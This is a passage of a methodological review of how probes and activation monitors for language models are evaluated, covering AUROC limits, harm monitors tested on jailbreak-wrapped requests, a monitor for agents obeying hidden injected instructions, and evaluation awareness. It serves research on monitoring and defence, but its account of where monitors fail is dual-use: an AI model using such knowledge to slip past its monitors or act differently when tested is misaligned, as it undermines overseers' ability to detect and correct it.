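The metric also changes how the models compare. The 4B model is well ahead of the 8B model on written answers, but their margins rank the conclusions equally well. The 8B model lost most of its accuracy to 113 responses that contained neither YES nor NO. In these two larger models, the probe adds only 0.010 and 0.008 to the AUROC of the margin.

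Prompt wording can shift the margins a lot. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing and answer words, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93), while the AUROC of the margin varied much less. Adding four worked examples to the prompt brought the 0.6B model's average margin almost exactly to zero and its accuracy to 82%. The base version of the model already had the bias towards YES, with a margin AUROC of 0.91, so the bias doesn't come from instruction tuning.

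A fitted threshold can transfer poorly to a different phrasing. When Villuri and colleagues applied one to a phrasing whose average margin was two standard deviations away, accuracy was only 63% to 75%. A threshold also can't correct a reversed ranking. When they replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one ordering of the options, and accuracy stayed near 50% wherever they put the threshold.

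Activation oracles can have the same problem. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that oracles based on Qwen models often answer "No" regardless of the question. Their accuracy is then near chance, although the difference between their scores for "Yes" and "No" is still a strong signal of the correct answer.

### When every probe scores near 100%

A metric isn't useful for comparing readouts, or stages of training, if all the results are close to the maximum. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) followed OpenCoder-1.5B, a code model, through training on two trillion tokens. Wilam fitted one probe for each of 164 elements of Python. The probes had to tell whether a word such as "for" was doing its normal job in the code or appeared somewhere else, for instance in a comment.

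| Training so far | Median accuracy | Median margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.653 | 3.2 |
| 4 billion tokens | 0.998 | 13.8 |
| 84 billion tokens | 0.999 | 16.5 |
| 2,034 billion tokens | 0.999 | 14.8 |

The first trained checkpoint had seen 0.2% of the training text, and the probes were already almost perfect. With 1,000 test prompts, accuracies of 0.998 and 0.999 differ by one error, so accuracy can't rank the later checkpoints. AUROC can't either, because its median was 1.000 at every trained checkpoint. Wilam also tried a harder task, distinguishing a "for" that opens a loop from a "for" inside a list expression, and the median was 0.999 from the first trained checkpoint on.

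The margin in the table is the distance between a held-out prompt's score and the probe's threshold. It kept changing after accuracy had stopped changing, rising and then falling in most of the 164 cases. It is harder to interpret than accuracy because it also depends on the length of the probe's weights and the size of the activations. A probe can also separate two things almost perfectly without revealing how the model represents them. Wilam found that the neurons responding most to the two uses of "for" overlapped by about 25%, compared with 5% by chance and 87% for two sets of prompts about the same use.

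Scores often saturate when fitting and test examples share a source. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), probes fitted to part of a deception dataset and tested on the rest had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets, so a ranking of methods on those nine would be mostly noise.

### Harm monitors at the same false-alarm rate

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 38 activation readouts for harmful requests on 15 models. All the activation monitors had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on held-out requests from familiar sources, so the researchers based their comparison on 2,248 reworded requests. The 1,712 harmful ones use slang, a respectable-sounding justification or a jailbreak (a wrapper designed to trick the model into answering). The 536 harmless ones have either a jailbreak wrapper or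 one or two violent-sounding words, as in a plan to "assassinate procrastination".

A model's refusals also serve as a harm detector with one fixed operating point. The median model refused 4.5% of the harmless requests and 32.1% of the harmful ones. For each model, the researchers set every readout's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless requests as the model refused, then counted the harmful requests it caught. The table shows medians for readouts at the last token of the request. Every method except Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model, was fitted on 2,000 examples per class.

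| Method | AUROC | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard (class averages, all layers) | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Linear probe | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| Small neural-network probe | 0.809 | 36.0% |
| Word counts | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Sentence embedding, logistic regression | 0.794 | 32.7% |
| Sentence embedding, small neural network | 0.811 | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.811 | 39.5% |
| The model's own refusals | – | 32.1% |

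Latent Guard has a much lower AUROC than the word-count classifier but catches about as many harmful requests. The linear probe and Llama Guard 3 have nearly the same AUROC, yet Llama Guard 3 catches 8 percentage points more of the harmful requests. AUROC covers all false-alarm rates, while the last column depends only on the few highest-scoring harmless requests.

The linear probe can look far better than the model when their false-positive rates aren't matched. The researchers also set the probe's threshold on ordinary requests, where the models refuse about 1% of the harmless ones. Among harmful requests that the models had answered, the probe then flagged 72% of those with a justification and 79% of those with a jailbreak. But it also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded requests.

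The choice of harmless requests used to set the threshold matters just as much. The linear probe caught 47 percentage points more than the refusals did when the threshold was set only on violent-sounding harmless requests, but 8 points fewer when it was set only on harmless requests with a jailbreak wrapper. The probe had learned to ignore alarming words because its fitting data included many harmless requests containing them, but it still gave high scores to jailbreak wrappers.

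Latent Guard's low AUROC has two separable causes. It compares each layer's activation with the average harmful and the average harmless activation, using cosine similarity, and averages the difference over all layers. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar changed this in two steps:

| Readout | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Cosines averaged over all layers | 0.65 |
| Direction between the class averages, one layer | 0.741 |
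| Learned direction, same layer | 0.806 |

Changing the layers and the form of the score added 0.09, and learning the weights added another 0.065. The weights were learned by logistic regression with a penalty that pulls the direction towards the one between the class averages instead of towards zero, and the penalty was then weakened. With 2,000 examples per class, the learned direction had a cosine of only 0.32 with its starting point.

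In the hallucination study, averaging across layers beat using a single layer, but the log-odds it used gave uninformative layers little influence. Latent Guard gives every layer the same weight, including the first few. A version that rescales the activations and omits the first quarter of the layers reached 0.70.

The extraction point also changed the verdict. Just before the reply begins, the original Latent Guard had an AUROC of 0.779 and caught 43.9% of the harmful requests. In 12 of the 15 models, it caught clearly more than the model's refusals did. To find out what the scores reflected at that point, the researchers used requests that one model refused and another answered, since a score that reflects only the request can't match both decisions. The Latent Guard scores largely followed each model's own decision, so they are an early and more finely graded version of the refusal rather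 than an independent check on it.

Part of this gain also comes from how the researchers counted refusals. They counted only replies that contained set phrases such as apologies, so they missed other ways of declining. An outside language model checked a sample of 135 replies to harmful requests that this rule had classed as answers, and judged that only 13 gave harmful help.

### From a good ranking to a usable alarm

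A detector can have an AUROC well above 0.9 and still be useless as an alarm. Suppose 6 of 100 negative cases score higher than every positive case, and the other 94 score lower than every positive case. The AUROC is 0.94, but any threshold that flags at most 5% of the negatives catches no positives.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes a monitor that watched an AI agent for signs that it would obey malicious instructions hidden in the data it was reading. The monitor's AUROC across individual attempts was 0.922, but at a threshold chosen to limit false alarms to 5% of tasks, it flagged none of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed at least once. With 38 tasks, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 8%. On a different dataset, of high-stakes messages, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 detected 64% of positives at the 5% threshold and 74% at the 10%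 threshold.

Counting false alarms per task makes the requirement stricter. The agent attempted each task ten times, and one alarm during a safe attempt is enough to interrupt the user. If each safe attempt has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten safe attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. AUROC over attempts does not measure this per-task rate.

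Setting a threshold also requires enough negative cases. Being 95% sure that the false-alarm rate is below 5% takes at least 59 independent negatives, because 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.05. A limit of 10% takes 29. Gao had 23 negatives in a test with web-browsing agents, so the procedure set no threshold, although the AUROC was 0.874. Even with enough cases, the threshold may not carry over to new data. In the experiment with hidden instructions, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 19% to 20%.

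Comparing methods at a fixed false-alarm rate doesn't always change their ranking. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found the same order as with AUROC, but larger gaps between methods. At a 10% false-alarm rate on one dataset, a probe caught 82% of positives on the model it was fitted to, but only 55% when transferred from other models.

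### Baselines that read only the text or the answer

A model computes its activations from the prompt, so they can't contain information about the label that the prompt lacks. Gao shows formally that a text classifier without any limits would do at least as well as any probe. When a probe beats a real text classifier, the activations have made the information easier to use, but this doesn't show that the model has private knowledge.

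In the harm study, the linear probe and the sentence-embedding classifier were the same kind of classifier, fitted to the same examples, and differed only in their input vectors. The probe's AUROC was 0.809, and the sentence-embedding classifier's was 0.794. The probe had a clear advantage only on harmful requests with a respectable-sounding justification, where its AUROC was 0.11 higher.

Text baselines matter even more when the label describes the model's own answer. Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions, which two language models then judged. In the 4B model, ten features of the written answer, such as its length and format, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot without activations. For predictions made before the answer began, four measures of difficulty,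 including prompt length and the number of premises, beat every probe on new data.

Another useful baseline removes the part of the prompt that the model needs to answer correctly. In the YES-or-NO task, a probe still had an AUROC of 0.817 when the prompt contained no premises, compared with 0.962 for the full prompt. Without premises, the probe was probably detecting which conclusions sound plausible. When the false conclusion used the same words as the true one in swapped roles, the AUROC was 0.592 without premises and 0.915 with them.

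Metadata alone can be enough to classify prompts, as with the first word of the BBH prompts in the evaluation-awareness experiment. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) therefore compares its probes with classifiers based on prompt length and special tokens. The study of conflicting instructions also includes a metadata baseline. *Represented but misread* (2026), which examines whether activations reveal a text's authorship, uses a fuller set of baselines: short sequences of characters, single words and word pairs, 14 statistics such as sentence length and punctuation, and the average token vector before the first layer.

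### Random directions, untrained models and shuffled labels

*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* examines a method for finding, without labels, a direction that represents truth. The method doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so its evaluation reverses all the answers if accuracy is below 50%. With this rule, random directions averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. The reversal alone can't explain that figure, because a readout unrelated to the labels would average only about 52% on 400 balanced test cases. Activations along most of the random directions must therefore have varied with truth.

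An accuracy of 95% looks less impressive next to the 75% that random directions reach than next to 50%. One of the method's developers replied that going from 75% to 95% still cuts the errors to a fifth. Both points are fair, but the random directions show that a high score isn't evidence that the method found the one direction that represents truth. Random directions also differ from content-free ones, which come from subtracting the activations of two prompts that differ in something irrelevant.

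An untrained model is another useful baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that a comparison with guessing does not separate structure the model computes from structure already present in the input. A model of the same design with random weights can separate them, because it passes the input along without having learned anything. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), a search for meaningful entries in the activations of Qwen3.5-4B had an average score of 0.801 in the trained model and 0.608 in a random one. Training therefore accounts for 0.19 of the trained model's 0.30 margin above chance.

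This baseline depends on which activations the probe is trained on. In Wilam's untrained model, probe accuracy was 0.653 on the residual stream and 0.802 on the hidden units of the MLP layers, although Wilam tested fewer elements of the language on the hidden units. Near-perfect accuracy after training is therefore a larger gain on the residual stream.

Fitting a probe to shuffled labels tests the probing procedure rather than the model. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used this test on a flexible attention probe that predicted the final answer of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with 88% accuracy. The same probe fitted to random labels did no better than chance on test cases, which is evidence against leaks between fitting and test data. But shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else, including prompt length, so a probe that uses only prompt length would also pass.

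### Control tasks and selectivity

A flexible probe could also learn the task by itself, using the activations only to identify each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk on part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can do well only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

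| Probe on layer 1 of ELMo, an early language model | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The neural network is 0.1 points more accurate, but it can memorise nearly all of the random tags, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence that the activations represent parts of speech. Selectivity also reversed the ranking of ELMo's layers. With the linear probe, layer 1 had higher accuracy than layer 2 (97.2 vs. 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 vs. 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1 may score higher on the real task only because each word's identity is easier to read from it.

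*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through prompts. It reached 74.5% on the control task, which made it look the least selective of the probes tested, while the comparison with random models had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags must come entirely from the probe, since the activations may contain what is needed to solve the task.

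*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. A probe that memorises a long list needs more bits than one that uses a simple pattern, even if both are equally accurate.

Researchers can also design a control for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's reasoning lead to the right answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position, which leaves this shortcut intact. The real probes beat the control by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in another, so they detect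 more than position.

### Improvement without new information

One way to test whether activations add information to a model's output is to fit one probe to the output alone and another to the output and activations together, then compare their errors. In *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) checked this method in a setting where the correct result was no improvement. They studied image classifiers and their "routing" signals, internal numbers that control, for example, which parts of the network process an image. The labels normally record whether the classifier was right. The researchers kept the real signals and confidence scores but replaced these labels with random ones whose probabilities depended only on confidence, so routing couldn't add any information.

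Small neural-network probes still showed a significant gain from routing in 308 of 600 evaluations, while linear probes showed none. The false gains arose because the software stopped training each neural network at its best validation accuracy, but the researchers compared the probes by log loss, the cross-entropy on held-out data. Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a probability falls, so it can stop improving while the probabilities are still poor.

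On average, this rule selected training round 18 for the confidence-only probe and round 37 for the probe with routing, while the best rounds by log loss were 56 and 42. The confidence-only baseline had stopped much too early, which made the probe with routing look better. When Liang and colleagues used the same training runs but chose the stopping point by log loss, false gains fell from 50 of 120 evaluations to none. When they replaced the routing signals with random numbers, the same change reduced false gains from 80 to none.

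The corrected comparison had the opposite weakness. When the researchers added a small real signal, worth about 0.005 nats (a unit of information), the comparison missed it in all 20 trials in each of two settings. A permutation test detected it in 11 trials in one setting and 10 in the other. This test repeatedly shuffles the routing signals among images while preserving their estimated relationship with the output, then checks whether the real assignment gives an unusually large gain.

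The simple comparison can mislead even with perfect training. Suppose a model's output *x* is −1, 0 or 1, and the label depends only on *x*². A linear probe on *x* can't use this relationship. Adding *x*² as a second input improves the probe, even though *x*² contains no information that isn't already in *x*. An activation can likewise help a probe by presenting the output's information in a form the probe can use more easily.

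### Which metric answers which question

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) separates three choices that evaluators often conflate. The target is what a score should track, the criterion determines whether a case meets the target, and the metric measures how well the score tracks the target. In the harm study, a different criterion for refusals would have changed the result even with the same scores and metric.

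The share of positives in everyday use also matters. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) uses AUROC to compare models with different error rates because AUROC doesn't depend on that share. For the same reason, AUROC is a poor guide to how many alarms will be correct. If 1% of cases are positive and a monitor catches 74% of them with a 10% false-alarm rate, only about 7% of its alarms are correct. The area under the precision–recall curve, which plots the share of alarms that are correct against the share of positives caught, does depend on the share of positives, which is also its chance level.

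| Question | Metric | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Do positive cases tend to score higher? | AUROC | The model's output margin; a text classifier |
| Are the yes-or-no decisions right? | Accuracy or balanced accuracy | The same scores with a fitted threshold |
| How much does an alarm catch? | Share caught at a fixed false-alarm rate per task | The model's own behaviour at the same rate |
| How many alarms are right? | Precision, at the expected share of positives | The share of positives |
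| Are the predicted probabilities right? | Log loss | A constant prediction |
| Could the probe have memorised the task? | Selectivity | A less flexible probe |
| Do activations add to the output? | Reduction in log loss | A permutation test that keeps their relationship with the output |

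## Why rankings of models change with the prompt and the average

Researchers also use readouts to compare models. They compute one score per model, rank the models, and sometimes plot the scores against model size. Two studies did this for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, and found opposite trends.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters from the Gemma-3, Phi-3, GPT-OSS and LLaMA-3.1 families. They built a difference-in-means direction at every layer from 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", each with two possible answers. They scored 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, each labeled as a test or as real use, and averaged each prompt's score over its tokens. A model's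 score is the largest distance of its AUROC from 0.5 at any layer. These scores rose with model size, in what the paper describes as a power law.

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, followed nearly the same recipe, with the same kind of direction and the same scoring prompts, but tested 11 other models:

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Highest AUROC over layers |
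|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.711, 0.791, 0.792, 0.690, 0.754, 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 0.756, 0.660, 0.586 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | 0.873, 0.694 |

In Gemma 2, the scores fell as model size increased, and in Qwen 2.5 they followed no steady trend. Across all 11 models, the correlation between AUROC and the logarithm of size is about −0.55, but it weakens to about −0.2 without the smallest Llama and the largest Gemma.

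The choice of models may explain part of the disagreement. Chaudhary and colleagues left out the Qwen models, whose scores did not rise with size, because they suspected these models had seen benchmark data in training. Manek looked for signs that the models had memorised the scoring prompts and found none.

A larger study, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), used a different measure and found a weak upward trend with model size. It asked 37 open models to classify conversations as tests or real use. AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size, while instruction tuning added 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family.

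### Thirty-six wordings of one contrast

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, August 2026) tested how much such trends depend on the framing pair. Noël wrote six texts stating that the model is being evaluated and six stating that it is in ordinary use, and placed each around identical task text. Each of the 36 possible pairs gave one direction per model, the difference between the average activations under the two framings. Noël then scored the same 400 prompts as the earlier studies and took the largest distance from 0.5 across layers.

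The table shows three of the 36 framing pairs in four Qwen2.5 models. All three pairs use the same evaluation text, which describes supervisors watching a trial, so only the deployment text differs.

| Deployment text | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
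| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who used only the first text would report that awareness grows with model size, but one who used only the third would report that it shrinks. Over all 36 framing pairs, the correlation between awareness and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. The smallest model ranked first under 11 pairs and the largest under 14.

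Four points can easily produce a strong correlation by chance, so Noël checked whether the trends were repeatable. Noël split the 400 prompts into halves 20 times and calculated the slope for every framing pair in each half. The slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after correcting for using only half of the prompts, so each framing pair produces a fairly consistent trend in these four models. The trend may not reflect a general effect of size, however, because it could come from quirks of one or two of the models.

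Noël also found trends in both directions in two other model families. The trends ranged from −0.62 to +0.999 across six sizes of Qwen3 and from −0.84 to +0.995 across four sizes of OLMo-2. Most framing pairs gave a positive trend (67% in Qwen3 and 83% in OLMo-2), but a researcher who tested only one pair would have had a one-in-three chance of finding the opposite in Qwen3 and a one-in-six chance in OLMo-2.

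The directions also depend on the wording. Two directions from the same framing pair but separate halves of the task texts had a cosine of 0.9995, while two from different framing pairs had a cosine of only 0.37. A stability check that only resampled the task texts would have missed the main source of variation.

### How much of a score belongs to the model

Noël analysed these results with generalizability theory, a branch of statistics for measurements that depend on choices such as the examiner or the exam questions. It divides the variation in scores by source: differences between models, prompts that raise or lower every model's score, and interaction, where a prompt suits some models better than others.

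An invented example with three models and three prompts shows how this works. The scores are AUROCs multiplied by 100.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 84 | 70 | 68 | 74 |
| Model B | 76 | 74 | 60 | 70 |
| Model C | 68 | 66 | 64 | 66 |
| Mean | 76 | 70 | 64 | 70 |

Each prompt puts the models in a different order because of the interaction between model and prompt. Prompt 1 is easier, but that alone would raise all three scores equally and leave the order unchanged. Model B averages 70 and Prompt 2 is of average difficulty, so we would expect B to score 70 on it. B scores 74, and the extra 4 points are the interaction.

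Six of the nine scores differ from their expected value by 4 points, and the other three match it. The squared differences add up to 96. Dividing by (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4 gives an interaction variance of 24. The variance of the three model means is 16, but the interaction would make the means differ even if the models were equally good. With three prompts, the interaction contributes 24/3 = 8 to this variance, which leaves 8 for real differences between the models.

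The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in the models' average scores that comes from real differences. With *k* prompts, it is

$$G=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}+\sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}/k}$$

In the example, *G* is 8/(8 + 24) = 0.25 with one prompt and 0.50 with three. It takes 12 prompts to reach 0.80, which *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) gives as the usual standard for decisions about individual cases.

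This coefficient is for rankings. Reporting a model's level, such as an AUROC of 0.84, also requires accounting for prompts that raise every score. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) defines an absolute coefficient for this purpose, which adds the variance between prompts to the denominator. That variance is 28 in the example, so with one prompt the absolute coefficient is 8/(8 + 28 + 24), or 0.13.

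Noël's formula also includes the prompts that the direction scores, which I'll call items here to keep them apart from the framing pairs. With *k* framing pairs and *n* samples of items, it is

$$G=\frac{\sigma^2_{m}}{\sigma^2_{m}+\sigma^2_{mw}/k+\sigma^2_{mi}/n+\sigma^2_{\text{res}}/kn}$$

where *m* stands for the model, *w* for the wording, *i* for the items and "res" for what remains.

Differences between the four Qwen2.5 models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores, and *G* was 0.018 for one framing pair and one sample of items.

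With a single framing pair, *G* stays below 0.021 however many items there are, because the interaction between model and wording remains. That limit implies that the interaction is about 47 times as large as the real variance between models, compared with three times in the example above. Adding framing pairs raises *G* towards 0.541, but no higher, because the interaction between models and items remains.

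### How many framing pairs are enough

Noël gives three answers for reaching 0.80, based on different assumptions:

- About nine framing pairs are enough if the models really differ as much as the published scores suggest.
- Ten are enough with the differences measured in OLMo-2.
- An analysis that treats the evaluation and deployment texts as separate sources of variation requires 56 evaluation texts.

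Nine framing pairs are too few for models that are nearly alike. Manek's published scores for the four Qwen2.5 models span 0.102, but the models' averages over Noël's 36 framing pairs span only 0.023. Given the variance measured in these models, adding framing pairs is not enough to reach 0.80 without also adding items.

The separate analysis matters because the 36 pairs reuse the same 12 texts, so they contain less information than 36 independent pairs would. Treating the pairs as independent gives the full experiment a coefficient of 0.629, and accounting for the reuse lowers it to 0.257.

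All of these figures are imprecise because they come from so few models. For example, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares five models on four safety benchmarks, running each in four kinds of surrounding software, and finds a coefficient of 0.251 with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. In Noël's other two families, the model's share of the variance was 3.2% (Qwen3) and 13.1% (OLMo-2), so the 0.8% doesn't hold across families. But in all three, the interaction between model and wording accounted for more of the variance than the model alone did.

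Details that papers rarely mention can matter even more than the wording. Noël wrote 12 versions of the analysis that all fit the published descriptions but differed in choices such as which layers counted, whether blank tokens entered the average, and how the prompt file marked the end of a line. When Noël added the version as a factor, it accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. At one point in the project, a change in line endings alone reversed the sign of a main result. Chaudhary and colleagues saw a similar effect on GPT-OSS-20B when they tried three chat templates (the fixed text that marks the turns of a conversation). The default template gave a much higher score than the other two.

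### Directions with no content

A direction that has nothing to do with evaluation can score almost 0.2 above chance, so a score of 0.2 above chance may not be evidence of evaluation awareness. Noël showed this with a version of the control task. In Manek's set, every question appears with both answers, and the direction is the average difference between the two. Noël randomly reversed the sign of each question's difference before averaging, which removes any consistent meaning, and repeated this 200 times.

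These content-free directions reached 70% to 116% of Manek's published scores for the four Qwen2.5 models. For the 7B model, the published score was 0.190, and the content-free directions averaged 0.220 with one prompt format and 0.203 with the other. Noël used two formats because Manek's released code contains both and doesn't record which one produced the published scores. One model scored at least two standard deviations above the content-free average with the first format, and two other models did with the second.

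Taking the best of many layers and ignoring the sign raises the score of any direction. The 400 scoring prompts also make the task easy. The prompts labelled as tests are artificial multiple-choice questions about the model's situation, and the rest are real requests from users. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, using words such as "choice" and "would" for tests and "write" and "message" for real use. A random direction that happens to correlate with the multiple-choice format will therefore partly separate the classes.

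In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) reached a similar conclusion by varying the format and context of prompts separately. The output of standard probes depended mostly on the format. Nayan and colleagues used the same dataset to test the models' own judgements. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B had an AUROC of 0.508, compared with 0.676 on ordinary conversations.

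### What is left of the two published trends

Noël reanalysed both studies using the data both teams had released. The trend in Chaudhary and colleagues' study held after the one correction Noël could make, which was to subtract the score that picking the best layer would produce by chance. The correlation with size fell only from +0.600 to +0.561. The content-free control would be a harder test, but it requires running all 15 models. Noël also found that two of the released score files have their rows and columns swapped compared with the others, and that the sign of a published trend depends on which arrangement is right.

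Manek's main claim, that the layer with the highest AUROC moves from late in small models to early in large ones, held up less well. In Qwen 2.5, for example, that layer was 97% of the way through the 3B model and 3% of the way through the 32B model. But AUROC is often nearly the same at many layers, so small changes in the data can move the peak a long way. When Noël resampled the items, the best layer moved across 26% of the network in the median model and 83% in the most extreme one. The peak's position is therefore too unstable to show whether the shift with model size is real.

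One could object that Noël created the variation by writing unusually diverse framing pairs. Noël replies that the 36 pairs cover what researchers actually do, since both published correlations lie within the range the pairs produced. This is a weak defence, because a range from −0.99 to +0.94 includes almost any correlation. The content of the texts is a better defence. They describe an agent at work, an app and a private chat, which are all ordinary descriptions of deployment that a researcher could reasonably choose. Noël accepts that the 36 pairs were designed, not sampled from researchers' wordings, so the exact size of the effect is specific to this set. Collecting framing pairs from many independent teams would give a better estimate.

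Noël also attributes the disagreement between the two studies to wording, which is harder to accept because both studies describe a set of 203 questions from the same earlier work, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. If the questions were the same, the opposite trends must come from differences in models, prompt formats or processing. Noël's experiment still shows that different wording could have reversed a trend like these, which is reason enough not to rely on either trend.

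### A ranking that barely changes

Other rankings are much more stable. *GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, June 2026) compared 40 models trained on DNA sequences instead of text by fitting logistic regression to each model's activations. The comparison covered 100 tasks in 13 categories, such as recognising where a cell starts to copy a gene. It used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification.

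To find out whether the ranking depended on the probe, they took 11 models and one task from each category and replaced logistic regression with an MLP probe, a small neural network. Over the 143 model-task pairs, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.964. Part of this agreement only means that easy tasks are easy for both probes, but the models' average scores also had a rank correlation of 0.973. The six best models were:

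| Model | Logistic regression | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| GENERATOR-3B | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| GENERATOR-1.2B | 0.579 | 0.595 |
| LucaOne | 0.573 | 0.600 |
| GenomeOcean-4B | 0.552 | 0.552 |
| Omni-DNA-1B | 0.550 | 0.542 |
| GenomeOcean-500M | 0.536 | 0.535 |

Both probes have the same models in the top three and the top five, although the second and third swap places.

This stability is most likely due to the large differences between the models. The 11 models' averages range from 0.427 to 0.605, while changing the probe raised a model's average by a mean of only 0.011. By contrast, the four models' averages in Noël's experiment spanned only 0.023, and changing the deployment text alone moved the 7B model's score from 0.130 to 0.217. Scores near the maximum can also make a ranking unreliable, as with the only measure in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* with a coefficient below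 0.80.

Averaging over tasks also helps, because it cancels much of the interaction between models and tasks. On single tasks, the rank correlation between the two probes ranged from 0.98 to −0.08, and was lowest on a task where the models were nearly tied. The fitting data may matter as well. Ledneva and colleagues fitted and tested each probe on labelled examples of the same task, so they had no framing pair to choose, while Noël took directions from one kind of text and applied them to another.

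Even this ranking depends on the logistic regression penalty and the number of labelled examples. When Ledneva and colleagues varied the penalty, the correlation between the rankings from two penalties was as low as 0.436. LucaOne's average ranged from 0.415 to 0.614, so it would have beaten GENERATOR-3B, whose best average was 0.603, if each model had used its best penalty. With ten-shot training, which uses very few labelled examples, the best model changed in 8 of the 13 categories. The model with the most wins came first on only 20 of the 100 tasks, so the best model on average is often not the best for a particular task.

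### Three averages, three winners

Suppose three models have these AUROCs on four tasks:

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Task 2 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Task 3 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Task 4 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Mean score | **0.74** | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Average rank | 2.0 | **1.5** | 2.5 |
| Worst score | 0.59 | 0.54 | **0.66** |

X has the highest mean because of its very high score on Task 4. Y has the best average rank because it wins three tasks, and its two narrow wins count as much as X's large one. Z never wins but never does badly. Similarly, each of the four readouts tested on the § sign ranked first under at least one rule.

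The mean is suitable when all four tasks are expected to come up equally often and a gain of 0.1 matters equally on each. The worst score is suitable for a safety monitor that an attacker might steer towards its weakest task. Average rank is useful when the scores are on different scales, but the order of two models can depend on which other models are included. If three weak models were added, with scores of about 0.60 on Task 4 and 0.50 on the rest, Y would drop from third to sixth on Task 4. Its average rank would become 2.25, and X would move into first place with 2.0, although neither model's scores had changed.

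*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked language models on each of the 57 subjects in the MMLU benchmark by combining their ranks for accuracy, speed and length of output. In 44 subjects, it found a case where adding one model reversed the order of two others. Comparing models in pairs and preferring the one that wins on most measures avoids this problem but can produce a cycle. On formal logic, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Arrow's theorem, a 1950 result about voting, proves that no rule based only on rankings can avoid both problems for every possible set of results, unless it lets a single measure decide the order or sometimes fails to rank a model above one it beats on every measure.

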